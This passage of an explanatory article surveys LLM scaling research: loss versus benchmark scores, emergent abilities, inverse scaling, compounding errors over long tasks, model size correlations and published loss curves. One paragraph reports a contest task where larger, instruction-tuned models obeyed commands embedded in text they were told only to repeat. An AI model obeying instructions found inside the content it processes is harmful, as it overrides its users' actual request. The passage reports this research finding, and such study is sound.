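Small differences in the test also affected the trends. Lourie and colleagues found ten tasks that a second research group had used with some of the same training text. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in Gadre's experiments but improved steadily in the second group's, which offered more answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the second group's models showed no clear trend because their losses were too close together, but a trend appeared among Gadre's models, whose losses covered a wider range.

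The 39% figure is the share of tasks in one set of experiments whose scores closely followed a simple curve. Lower loss can still help on the other tasks. A breakthrough task, for example, counts as unpredictable even though larger models do much better on it. The original study also made weaker claims about single tasks than about averages, and found clearer trends when it combined dozens of benchmarks. A developer can probably predict that a model with lower loss will do better overall, but has much less reason to trust a forecast for a single task.

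### Apparent jumps in ability

Breakthrough tasks attracted attention because they suggested that a larger model might acquire an ability without warning. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long and a model gets credit only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰. The table shows five imaginary models, each larger than the one before.

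| Model | Each token right | Average wrong tokens per answer | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| B | 60% | 4 | 0.6% |
| C | 70% | 3 | 2.8% |
| D | 80% | 2 | 10.7% |
| E | 90% | 1 | 34.9% |

The models improve steadily, each making one fewer mistake per answer than the one before. But if the score counts only fully correct answers, the last model looks like a sudden improvement after three models that seemed useless. On a test of 100 questions, models A and B would probably both score zero, which hides the small difference between them. A model that got 99% of tokens right would score about 90%.

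The team found this pattern when they tested GPT-3 models of four sizes on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. When the answer was four or five digits long, accuracy seemed to jump as the models grew. When the team counted wrong tokens instead, the same answers improved smoothly with size. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest models got some sums exactly right, more often than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, over 92% of the abilities that researchers had labelled emergent appeared under just two scoring methods, neither of which gave partial credit.

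The argument is convincing for these cases, but it doesn't cover every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* rescored MMLU and a similar Chinese exam with the probability of the correct answer, which can rise gradually. Performance still stayed flat until the loss fell below a certain point, then improved. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained models on addition, starting each from a different random initialization. The results formed two clusters, one good and one bad, even when the score was a continuous measure of the largest error on any token. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that scoring explains some reported jumps and not others. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo themselves said their work didn't rule out real emergent abilities.

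Smoother scoring may not make forecasts much better, either. In the 2023 work, some jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared error of a model's probabilities. But the 2024 study of multiple-choice tests found that the Brier score was no easier to predict from compute than the right option's share of the probability, because both also depend on the probabilities of the wrong options. And for many purposes, such as accounting, the all-or-nothing score is the useful one, because a total with one wrong digit is no use.

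### When bigger models did worse

A few tests seemed to show larger models getting worse, a pattern called inverse scaling. The best-known early example is *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a set of 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a common misconception. A model that learns to predict human writing may also learn these misconceptions. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, predicted seven years of bad luck, while the smallest, with 350 million, described mirrors.

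The best model gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size. The scoring helps explain this, because Lin and colleagues counted an answer as truthful if it said nothing false, so even "no comment" and irrelevant remarks counted. Larger models gave more informative answers, which gave them more chances to be wrong.

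The choice of questions also worked against large models. The team wrote some questions, tried them on the largest GPT-3, and threw out those it consistently got right. They kept 437 and used what they had learned to write another 380. But GPT-Neo/J, which they hadn't used to select questions, showed the same trend. They also changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, and larger models did better on these versions in every family. So the larger models could handle the form of the questions, and probably did worse on the originals because of the misconceptions.

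McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, looked for more examples through a public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize. Each entrant submitted at least 300 test questions, and the organisers ran them on models trained with between about 10¹⁸ and 10²³ FLOP. The models included private ones from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that an entrant couldn't win by finding a quirk of the public ones. Hired workers checked that the answers were correct. Of 99 entries, 11 won third prizes of $5,000. Nobody won a second prize or the $100,000 grand prize, partly because no entry showed convincingly that the failure would matter in real use.

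McKenzie and colleagues suggested four causes. A model may repeat text it has memorised when the prompt asks for something else, or copy reasoning errors that are common in its training text. It may do an easier task that resembles the one it was given, or follow an accidental pattern in the examples. The table gives one task for each cause, with results from two later models, Google's PaLM with 540 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-4.

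| Task | Typical mistake of larger models | PaLM, largest size | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete "Absence makes the heart grow" with the word "heavy" | Writing "fonder" | Slight recovery, still below the smallest PaLM | Worse than chance and than every GPT-3 model |
| Judge the argument "If John has a pet, he has a dog; he has no dog; so he has no pet" | Calling it invalid | Partial recovery, still below the smallest PaLM | Nearly perfect |
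| Choose the new fact that would help explain someone's decision | Choosing a fact already given | Still getting worse with size | Good |
| Judge a bad bet that happened to win, after examples in which only good bets won | Calling it a good decision | Strong recovery | Perfect |

Many of the smaller models were only guessing, so these curves don't always mean that an ability disappeared. A model that guesses between two options scores 50%, while one that has learned to recognise the famous saying, but not to follow the instruction, scores close to zero. On the logic task, the right answer was "yes" every time, so a small model could score 100% just by favouring that word.

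### Reversals at larger scale

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) reported the PaLM results in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*. The largest PaLM had used about five times as much compute as any model in the contest's original tests. With it included, only four of the 11 tasks still showed inverse scaling. On six tasks scores fell with size and then rose again, and on one they rose throughout. The team suggested, but didn't directly test, that medium-sized models are good enough to do the easier, misleading task, and larger ones can identify the real one.

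When performance recovered at larger model sizes, the recovery was often only partial, and on several tasks the largest model was still no better than the smallest. Adding help to the prompt made a bigger difference. With one worked example, none of the four remaining tasks got steadily worse with size. When the example also included written reasoning, models of every size were almost perfect on the logic task.

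Performance can also improve with scale and then decline. One contest task asked models to repeat or capitalise sentences and ignore any commands inside them. Performance improved up to about 10²¹ FLOP of training compute and then got worse, as models became good enough at following instructions to obey the commands. Models fine-tuned to be helpful were among the worst at the largest scales. A developer who had tested only the smaller models would have expected steady improvement.

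TruthfulQA's multiple-choice version also has a flaw. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a few simple rules could score 79.6% on it without seeing the questions. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* responded with a two-option version. Models scored about the same on both versions, so the flaw probably hadn't raised their scores much. The 2021 result came mainly from people grading written answers, which the flaw doesn't affect.

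Researchers still find smaller cases of inverse scaling. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identified 115 problems in standard benchmarks on which larger models did worse, in families including Llama, Qwen and Gemma. These were 3.9% to 11.3% of the problems, depending on the benchmark. The paper selected them for this pattern, so some may be there by chance. It also found that requiring short answers could put the larger models ahead, which suggests that they did worse partly because their answers were longer. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) found tasks on which a model of fixed size did worse when it reasoned for longer.

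The exceptions are real but make up a small share of tasks, and many were found by people looking for them. Several have disappeared with larger models or better prompts.

### What small gains are worth over many steps

Loss falls more and more slowly as models grow, and scores on short tests level off as they approach 100%. It might seem that a developer gains little by continuing. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue that this overlooks long tasks. If a model gets each step right with probability p, its errors are independent, and one error ruins the task, then it completes H steps with probability p to the power H. This is the same arithmetic as in the ten-token example. Solving for the length at which the model succeeds with probability s gives

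$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 |

Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point to the score on a short test but makes the feasible task ten times longer. It also means making a tenth as many errors, which may take a lot more compute. If errors per step fell only as fast as the part of the loss above its floor, then by the refitted loss formula this improvement would take roughly 400,000 times the compute, and doubling the length of the task would take about 50 times. Errors may well fall faster than that, but we can't tell from the formula for H, because it doesn't include the compute needed to raise p.

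Sinha and colleagues measured the effect of model size with a task that needed no outside knowledge or planning. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. They tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion, and had them answer without writing out any reasoning.

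All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, so a short test would hardly have separated them. The larger models stayed accurate for clearly more turns, and the benefit of size didn't seem to shrink. The team didn't try to fit a scaling law because each family had at most four sizes.

Even the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below a 50% chance of a perfect record within 15 turns. If it had stayed 99% accurate, it would have lasted 69 turns, but its accuracy fell as the task went on, so the assumption of a constant error rate was wrong. The team found two reasons by editing the record of earlier turns. When they corrected every past answer, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so the length of the text alone reduced accuracy. Inserting mistakes lowered accuracy further, and more mistakes lowered it more, because the models continued the pattern of errors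 in the record.

Larger models largely overcame the difficulty with length. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 if the record of their earlier answers contained no mistakes. But even these models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering didn't show this effect, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

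The assumptions can also make the formula too pessimistic. A model that notices and fixes a mistake can finish a task that the formula would count as failed. Errors may also cluster in a few unusually hard tasks, leaving the model reliable on the rest. On the other hand, the steps in real work are rarely equally difficult. If a model gets one necessary step right only half the time, its chance of completing the project is at most 50%, even if it does everything else perfectly. Sinha and colleagues accept that doing well at their adding task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

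They also tested how many numbers a model could add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. If errors were independent, those results would correspond to about 99.99% and 99.95% accuracy per step, a difference that almost no ordinary benchmark could detect. Reasoning mattered more than size here. DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters in total, and Kimi K2, with about a trillion, could add no more than six numbers when they had to answer immediately. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version of V3, could add more than 100.

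## Comparisons of released models: how much size explains

Most people choose among models that others have already trained, and want to know whether the larger of two is likely to be better. Researchers study this by giving the same test to many released models and plotting the scores against parameter count, usually on a logarithmic scale. They often summarise the plot with a correlation, r, which is 0 if there is no straight-line relation and 1 if every point lies on a rising line. Its square, R², is the share of the variation in scores that the best-fitting line accounts for.

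### Five tasks

Size is a good guide to how many facts a model can recall. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million published works, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. A program checked each reference against scholarly databases, and a language model judged whether it was relevant. Among 16 dense models (which use all their parameters for every token) with 1 to 405 billion parameters, size predicted the results with an R² of 0.79. Adding mixture-of-experts models, plotted by total parameters, increased the sample to 28 and lowered R² to 0.71.

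The program could confirm only 22 of the 215 references from the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B. On political science, the model listed one book eight times with different publication dates, and only one other work. The papers that larger models recalled correctly were more obscure, with a median of 806 citations for the 405-billion-parameter Llama, compared with 2,419 for an 8-billion-parameter version.

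These R² values are for each model's average over all 24 topics, which hides how much its recall varies from topic to topic. For single topics, size accounted for 42% of the variation, and the number of published works accounted for another 18%. The fitted formula is

$$\text{quality} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(1.48\log_{10}P \,+\, 0.46\log_{10}S \,-\, 5.19)}},$$

where P is the number of parameters in billions and S is the number of works on the topic. For a topic with 10,000 works, it predicts a quality of 0.12 for a model with 8 billion parameters, 0.35 for one with 70 billion and 0.62 for one with 405 billion. For a topic with only 32 works, even the largest of these gets 0.35. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion total parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on rural school dropout.

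Professional exams also require a lot of stored knowledge. In *JFinBench*, Sugiura, Makino and Ishida (2026) tested 12 models on 321 questions from Japanese exams in accounting, tax, financial planning and banking. For the nine open-weight models, the correlation between score and total parameters was 0.82. But Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 83.4, 3.5 points more than Kimi K3, although both have 2.8 trillion parameters and differ only in post-training. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also beat three models about twice its size. Most wrong answers came from missing knowledge, and few from bad arithmetic. When the models could search the web and run programs, the gap between the best and worst open-weight models shrank from 32.5 points to 18.2.

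Singh and Vempati (2026), in *HEPTOOLBENCH 1.2*, had models write commands and settings for particle-physics software. They knew the sizes of 34 of the deployments (models running on a particular service) they tested, which ranged from 0.27 billion to 675 billion parameters. The rank correlation between size and score, which compares only the order of the models, was 0.74. But Qwen3 14B scored 0.815 and Phi-4 Reasoning Plus scored 0.336, though both have 14 billion parameters.

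The answer format also mattered a great deal. On five of the tasks, Singh and Vempati also let the models fill in a structured form, which ordinary software then converted into commands. Models below 50 billion parameters passed 81 of 125 attempts with the form, up from 2 when they had to write the commands themselves. The other models, which were larger or of unknown size, did worse without the form than the small models did with it, passing only 19 of 85 attempts.

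Size was less informative about reasoning over people's beliefs. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested 41 open-weight models on 192 short passages in which one character puts an object somewhere and another moves it. In half of the passages, the first character is away during the move, so a model that follows the story should expect that character to look in the old place. Parameter count, number of training tokens and instruction tuning together accounted for 44% of the variation in accuracy. Of these, only parameter count had a statistically significant effect, with each tenfold increase adding about 8 percentage points. The best model, OLMo 2 13B, was less than half the size of the largest and got 74.5% right, compared with 82.7% for people.

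Ozaki (2026), in *Benchmarking locally hosted language models for journal editorial work*, found no consistent relation between model size and performance. Ozaki gave 20 open-weight models eight tasks, such as checking a manuscript against a journal's guidelines, and the rank correlations ranged from −0.19 to 0.13. The largest model found 36 of 40 planted violations, but one about a fifth of its size found 33. The 120-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's gpt-oss found 16, while the 20-billion-parameter version found 19.

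This result is weak evidence for three reasons. Ozaki measured size in gigabytes on disk, which depends on both the number of parameters and how precisely each one is stored. For example, one Qwen model with 35 billion parameters appears three times, at 23, 38 and 71 gigabytes. Ozaki also used each model's best result but tried more prompts on some models, which gave them more chances to do well. Finally, the guideline task may not have needed a very capable model, since a short program without a language model found 31 of the 40 violations.

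### What a correlation means for two models

A correlation of 0.82 sounds high, but it doesn't directly tell a buyer how often the larger model is better. We can calculate this if we assume that size, on its logarithmic scale, and score follow a bivariate normal distribution. This means that both have bell-shaped distributions and that average score rises in a straight line with size. If we pick two models at random, the difference in their sizes and the difference in their scores also have correlation r. The larger model is better whenever both differences have the same sign, which happens with probability

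$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(r)}{\pi}.$$

At r = 0.82 this is about 81%, and at r = 0.89 (the square root of 0.79) it is about 85%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The table shows the formula's results for all five tasks, after converting rank correlations to the equivalent r.

| Task | Models | Reported relation | Chance that the larger of two is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall, dense models | 16 | R² = 0.79 | 85% |
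| Factual recall, by total parameters | 28 | R² = 0.71 | 82% |
| Japanese finance exams | 9 | r = 0.82 | 81% |
| Particle-physics software | 34 | Rank correlation 0.74 | 77% |
| False-belief reasoning | 41 | R² = 0.44 with two other predictors | At most 73% |
| Editorial tasks, by size on disk | 12 to 17 | Rank correlation −0.19 to 0.13 | 44% to 54% |

These are averages over all possible pairs, including pairs of very different sizes. For a particular pair, the probability is

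$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r\,d}{\sqrt{2(1-r^2)}}\right),$$

where d is the gap in log size, measured in standard deviations, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose r is 0.82 and one standard deviation corresponds to a factor of four in size. A model twice as large as another then has a 69% chance of being better, while one ten times as large has a 95% chance. Size is therefore useful for ruling out models that are much too small, but it does little to separate two models of similar size.

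### Why facts follow total parameters

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, explains that recall follows size so closely because a model has to store facts it can't work out from general knowledge, such as the year a particular bridge opened. If about 500 years are plausible, picking out the right one takes about 9 bits, because 2⁹ is 512. Earlier experiments suggest that models store roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. Better training can bring a model closer to this limit, but the model still needs at least about 9 bits to store the year. By contrast, a model can learn a method of reasoning once and apply it to many problems, so better data and post-training can do more to make up for a small size.

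Li compared the parameter counts of open-weight models with the benchmark scores their developers had published. The correlation was strongest on a test of pure recall and weakest on a test of difficult scientific reasoning. The last column shows how much scores rose each month among models of the same size.

| Benchmark | Models | R² with log parameters | Points gained per month at fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|
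| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| MMLU (broad exam) | 30 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder version) | 25 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 30 | 0.52 | 1.99 |

The pattern fits the explanation, although the sets of models differ and ten models is a very small sample. A model released a year after another of the same size would be expected to score about 24 points higher on GPQA Diamond but no higher on SimpleQA.

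A small model can reason well enough to score nearly as high as a much larger one on a mathematics exam. For *Evaluating Large Language Models on the 2026 Korean CSAT Mathematics Exam*, Pyeon, Heo and colleagues (2025) prepared the questions within two hours of their release, so no model could have trained on them. The 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss scored 95.7 out of 100, and Qwen 3 235B, with more than ten times as many parameters, scored a little over 97.

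Mixture-of-experts models allow storage to be separated from computation, because all of the experts can hold facts but only a few process any one token. Across 41 such models, Li found that total parameters accounted for 67% of the variation in factual accuracy and active parameters for 41%.

Controlled experiments support this. Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (*Mixture of Parrots*, 2024) added experts while keeping the number of active parameters fixed. Memorisation kept improving, but reasoning levelled off. They also proved that a model with experts of a certain width can't solve some problems about graphs (networks of points and links), however many experts it has, although a slightly wider dense model solves them easily.

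Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, varied total parameters, active parameters and the number of experts used per token under fixed compute budgets. Memorisation improved with more total parameters, while reasoning depended on having a suitable number of training tokens per parameter. Models with equal training loss usually get similar scores, but here those that did more computation per token reasoned better than others with the same loss.

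For a buyer comparing mixture-of-experts models, total parameters are more relevant to tasks that depend on stored facts, and active parameters are more relevant to reasoning. The training recipe may matter more than either.

### Estimating a hidden size

If stored knowledge depends on size, researchers can use it to estimate the size of a closed model. Li wrote 1,400 factual questions in seven levels of obscurity, dropped 89 that turned out to be ambiguous or wrong, and tested 93 open-weight models of known size on the rest. R² was 0.91, and each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 points. The fitted line is approximately

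$$\text{accuracy} = 0.242 + 0.159\,\log_{10} N,$$

with N in billions. A closed model that answers 70% of the questions correctly would have about 770 billion parameters by this formula. The 90% prediction interval is wide, from 240 billion to 2.5 trillion. When Li left out each known model in turn and estimated its size from the others, 72% of the estimates were within a factor of two.

The close fit is partly a result of how Li built the test. Li set the difficulty levels using six models of increasing size, and dropped questions that a smaller model got right but a larger one got wrong. Li also left some models out of the calibration because they refused too many questions or post-training had damaged their recall. The result on SimpleQA, which Li didn't design, is better evidence that recall increases with size, although it covers only ten models.

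Changes in behaviour can look like changes in size. Li's estimates for Claude Opus fall from about 1.3 trillion parameters in version 4.6 to 236 billion in version 4.8. Li attributes the drop to the later version refusing to answer more often, and treats the estimates for such cautious models as lower bounds. Reasoning before answering can make a model look larger. It raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy by 17.3 points, which on the fitted line is equivalent to a 12-fold increase in size.

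Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, used famous texts that almost every developer's training data should contain, such as the Bible, *Hamlet* and *Alice in Wonderland*. Nikolić took excerpts of 4 to 24 tokens from 37 of these texts and asked each model for the next word. This gave an accuracy for every text and excerpt length. A second set of figures subtracted the model's accuracy on obscure recent texts, to separate memory from general skill at guessing words. Principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted sum on which the models differ most, then reduced all 444 figures to a single score, z. For 19 dense models, the fitted relation was

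$$N = 41.18\,e^{0.62z}$$

billion parameters, with an R² of 0.95. When Nikolić left each model out and estimated its size from the rest, every estimate was within a factor of two.

The method was less precise for mixture-of-experts models, so Nikolić gave only lower bounds for them. The bounds were correct for all 16 models tested but ranged from 11% to 86% of the true size. Nikolić also gave only lower bounds for closed models, since they may have this design too. For GPT-4.1, the lower bound is 111 billion parameters, while Li's estimate is 2.2 trillion, with an interval from 677 billion to 6.9 trillion. The two results are compatible, but they leave a very wide range of possible sizes.

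Nikolić's method also assumes that the model still retains the texts and will complete them. Heavy fine-tuning on code might make a model forget literature, and a developer might deliberately train it not to reproduce books. Either would make the model seem smaller than it is.

### Capability density

Small models have improved quickly on many benchmarks. Xiao and colleagues proposed a measure of this in *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024). They first estimate how many parameters a model from a reference family would need to match a given model's benchmark scores. Dividing this by the model's actual parameter count gives its capability density:

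$$\rho = \frac{N_{\text{equivalent}}}{N_{\text{actual}}}.$$

A 4-billion-parameter model that performs as well as an 8-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2. The "densing law" is a straight line fitted to the logarithm of the highest density at each date,

$$\ln \rho_{\max} = At + B,$$

which gives a doubling time of ln 2 / A. According to *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026), the fit used 29 open-source base models, and density doubled about every 3.3 months. At that rate, a 7-billion-parameter model would match the best 70-billion-parameter model after about 11 months.

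Density is a relative measure that depends on the choice of reference models and benchmarks. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet measure a model's absolute capability accurately. Density can also rise without better training methods, because the formula divides by parameters rather than compute. For example, developers now train small models for a very long time, which makes them denser.

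*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) measures efficiency by training compute instead, using the MMLU-Pro scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Improvements shared across developers reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between the first part of this period and the last, about 20 months apart. Doubling every 3.3 months would raise density roughly 60-fold in that time. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 7.5-fold figure is an average trend after allowing for differences between developers, while the 60-fold figure describes the densest models. But the gap suggests that a rise in density shouldn't be read as an equal rise in training efficiency.

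The trend also doesn't seem to apply to factual knowledge. Li tested this on 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. Under the densing law, factual accuracy at a fixed size should have risen by about 1.3 points a month, but it rose by only 0.13, which was not significantly different from zero. So a new small model may match a much larger old one on reasoning, but probably not on factual knowledge.

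### What changes along with size

None of these comparisons shows what would happen if a developer made one model larger and changed nothing else. Newer models tend to be larger, but they also have better training data and post-training. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) combined many benchmark results statistically and found that release date alone accounted for about half of the variation in the main capability score. Release date and size explain much of the same variation, so it is hard to say how much is due to each. Differences in release date can also hide an effect of size as well as exaggerate it. In Ozaki's guideline task, a 17-gigabyte Qwen model found 33 violations, while an older 23-gigabyte one found 25.

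A model's developer also helps predict its score. Mertens and colleagues fitted each model's score to its training compute, release period and developer. Because these factors overlap, the researchers estimated each one's share of the variation by averaging its contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. Across all 809 models, compute accounted for 32% of the variation in scores and developer for 14%, while 47% was specific to individual models. Even after allowing for developer and release period, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th percentile.

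Compute still mattered a great deal. A tenfold increase would raise a score of 50% to about 69%. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of the best models' performance to compute, largely because the amount used for the top model grew about 5,000-fold over the period. Differences in recipe are large, but small compared with this growth in compute.

A developer's advantage on one test may not carry over to another. On MMLU-Pro, Microsoft's models appeared to use compute about 60 times as efficiently as those of small developers, the highest figure for any major company. Yet Microsoft's Phi-4 Reasoning Plus did very badly on particle-physics software, where three of its five structured answers contained no readable data. Smith and colleagues found similar differences in factual recall, where Llama models scored above the general trend and Gemma and Qwen models scored below it. Models of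 the same size differed by up to 0.23 on the researchers' quality scale of 0 to 1.

Many of the samples are also too small to give a precise correlation. If Sugiura and colleagues' nine models were a random sample, the 95% interval around r = 0.82 would run from about 0.34 to 0.96, and the larger of two models could be better from 61% to 91% of the time. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because three of the nine are versions of Kimi and two are versions of MiMo. A single model can even change the sign of the correlation: on Ozaki's figure-checking task, the ordinary correlation with size was 0.41, but it fell to −0.31 without one small, old model.

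The range of sizes matters as well. If sizes vary little, differences in recipe account for more of the variation in scores, and the correlation falls even though size has the same effect as before. Suppose r is 0.89 in a varied group of models. In a group whose log sizes have a third of the spread, it would be

$$\frac{0.89/3}{\sqrt{1-0.89^2+(0.89/3)^2}} \approx 0.55,$$

and the chance that the larger of two models is better would fall from 85% to 68%. This may be part of the reason why Ozaki found so little. On the text tasks, the largest model was only about eight times the size of the smallest, compared with 405 times for the dense models in Smith and colleagues' study. Buyers usually face an even narrower choice, because their hardware limits the size of model they can run. On Li's test, which follows size very closely, going from 27 billion to 32 billion parameters raises the predicted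 score by only 1.2 points.

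## Developers' records: pretraining loss against measured capability

Outsiders can calculate the pretraining loss of an open-weight model but not of a closed one. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published the losses of their base models, going back to the first versions of ChatGPT and Claude. These records contain little information about model size. Raschka wanted to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training compute, and Anthropic gave only a rough ceiling on compute for most of its recent models. But the records help show whether the base models that predict text best become the most capable products.

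### OpenAI's curve

Pachocki published losses for 13 models. OpenAI measured these losses on its internal source code (Cornelißen, 2026, *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*). The table combines values from *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) with two more recent ones from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report on OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures. The last column converts each loss L to e⁻ᴸ, the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the correct token.

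| Base model | Loss | Average probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 47% |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |

According to Pachocki, a model with a loss of about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects "further transformative capabilities" at 0.68 to 0.70, where the average probability would reach about 50%.

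Pachocki bases his case for loss on the link between prediction and compression. If a model gives a token probability p, a program can store that token in about −log₂ p bits, so a model that predicts text well can also compress it into a small file. A million tokens of OpenAI's code would take up about 179 kilobytes at GPT-3.5's loss and 137 at a loss of 0.76, not counting the model itself. A model may have to work out what a function is for to predict its last line. Pachocki thinks the ability that comes from this kind of training is the source of most of what AI systems can do, and that the many methods developers apply afterwards mostly make use of it.

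Loss is also a practical measure because it sums up a broad range of abilities in one number and doesn't level off near 100%, as benchmark scores do. Developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, and a sudden fall may be a sign of abilities that nobody has yet thought to test.

Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's pretraining losses in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the independent evaluator METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year since February 2026. If the faster rate continued, OpenAI's unreleased model would have a successor with a loss of 0.70 within about two and a half months and one at 0.68 within four. At the older rate, these would take roughly a year and a half and two and a half years, respectively. The faster rate is based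 on less than a year of models, so either forecast could be badly wrong.

Forecasting what a model with a given loss will be able to do is even harder. In a reply quoted by Mowshowitz, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. Pachocki matched losses to abilities after the fact, and the pattern gives no way to predict which abilities a model with a loss of 0.70 will have.

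### Equal loss, unequal scores

Anthropic replied on 4 December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published the losses of Claude models and compared them with a capability index. Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, was the lead author of the 2020 scaling-law study, and he still calls loss "an excellent research tool" for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. He objects to using it as a limit, because models with the same loss can end up with very different abilities.

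The table shows the cases from Kaplan's post that 凤凰网 reports. The third column gives scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, which adds hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks and so isn't directly comparable with the public one. The last column gives Epoch AI's public scores, with 90% intervals, as a check.

| Model | Loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 130.0 (fixed) |
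| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.1 (129.0 to 139.1) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.6 (138.1 to 143.5) |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 to 129.8 (three versions) |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 (139.9 to 143.8) |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 (143.9 to 148.9) |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 (131.4 to 139.3) |

The two indices broadly agree, so Anthropic's choice of benchmarks doesn't explain the pattern. The three Sonnets, released over eight months, had the same loss to three decimal places, yet the last scored 10.5 points higher than the first. Claude 3.6 added only 2.9 of those points, which could be noise. Most of the gain came with Claude 3.7, which could reason at length before answering. OpenAI's o1, also a reasoning model, scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o at the same loss. OpenAI probably built the two on the same base model or very similar ones.

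GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, is the clearest case of a better base model scoring below one with better post-training. It was larger than other models of the time, according to Mowshowitz, but it wasn't a reasoning model. Its loss was 0.026 lower than o3's, but it scored 12 points lower on Anthropic's index, and the two models' public intervals don't overlap. Even o4-mini, which OpenAI sold as a small model, scored 144.9 on the public index. Ranking these models by size or loss would have put GPT-4.5 first.

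Still, GPT-4.5 scored higher than GPT-4o, which also answered without long reasoning, by about 10 points on Anthropic's index and 7 to 9 points on the public one. Other improvements in the nine months between the two releases may explain some of that gap. Lower loss seems to have helped as expected when post-training was similar, but reasoning helped more.

Loss can't measure this second kind of gain. According to OpenAI, chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, doesn't lower perplexity. Some of the gain may not come from training. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that within a few months developers began using more reinforcement learning, had models reason in writing, and spent more compute on each answer. Reasoning models differ from earlier ones in all three ways, so index scores alone can't separate the effects.

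### The longer record

The gap between loss and capability also appears over a longer period. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Over that time, scores on Epoch AI's index rose from 125.8 to 152.0. The best score began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, while loss was flat.

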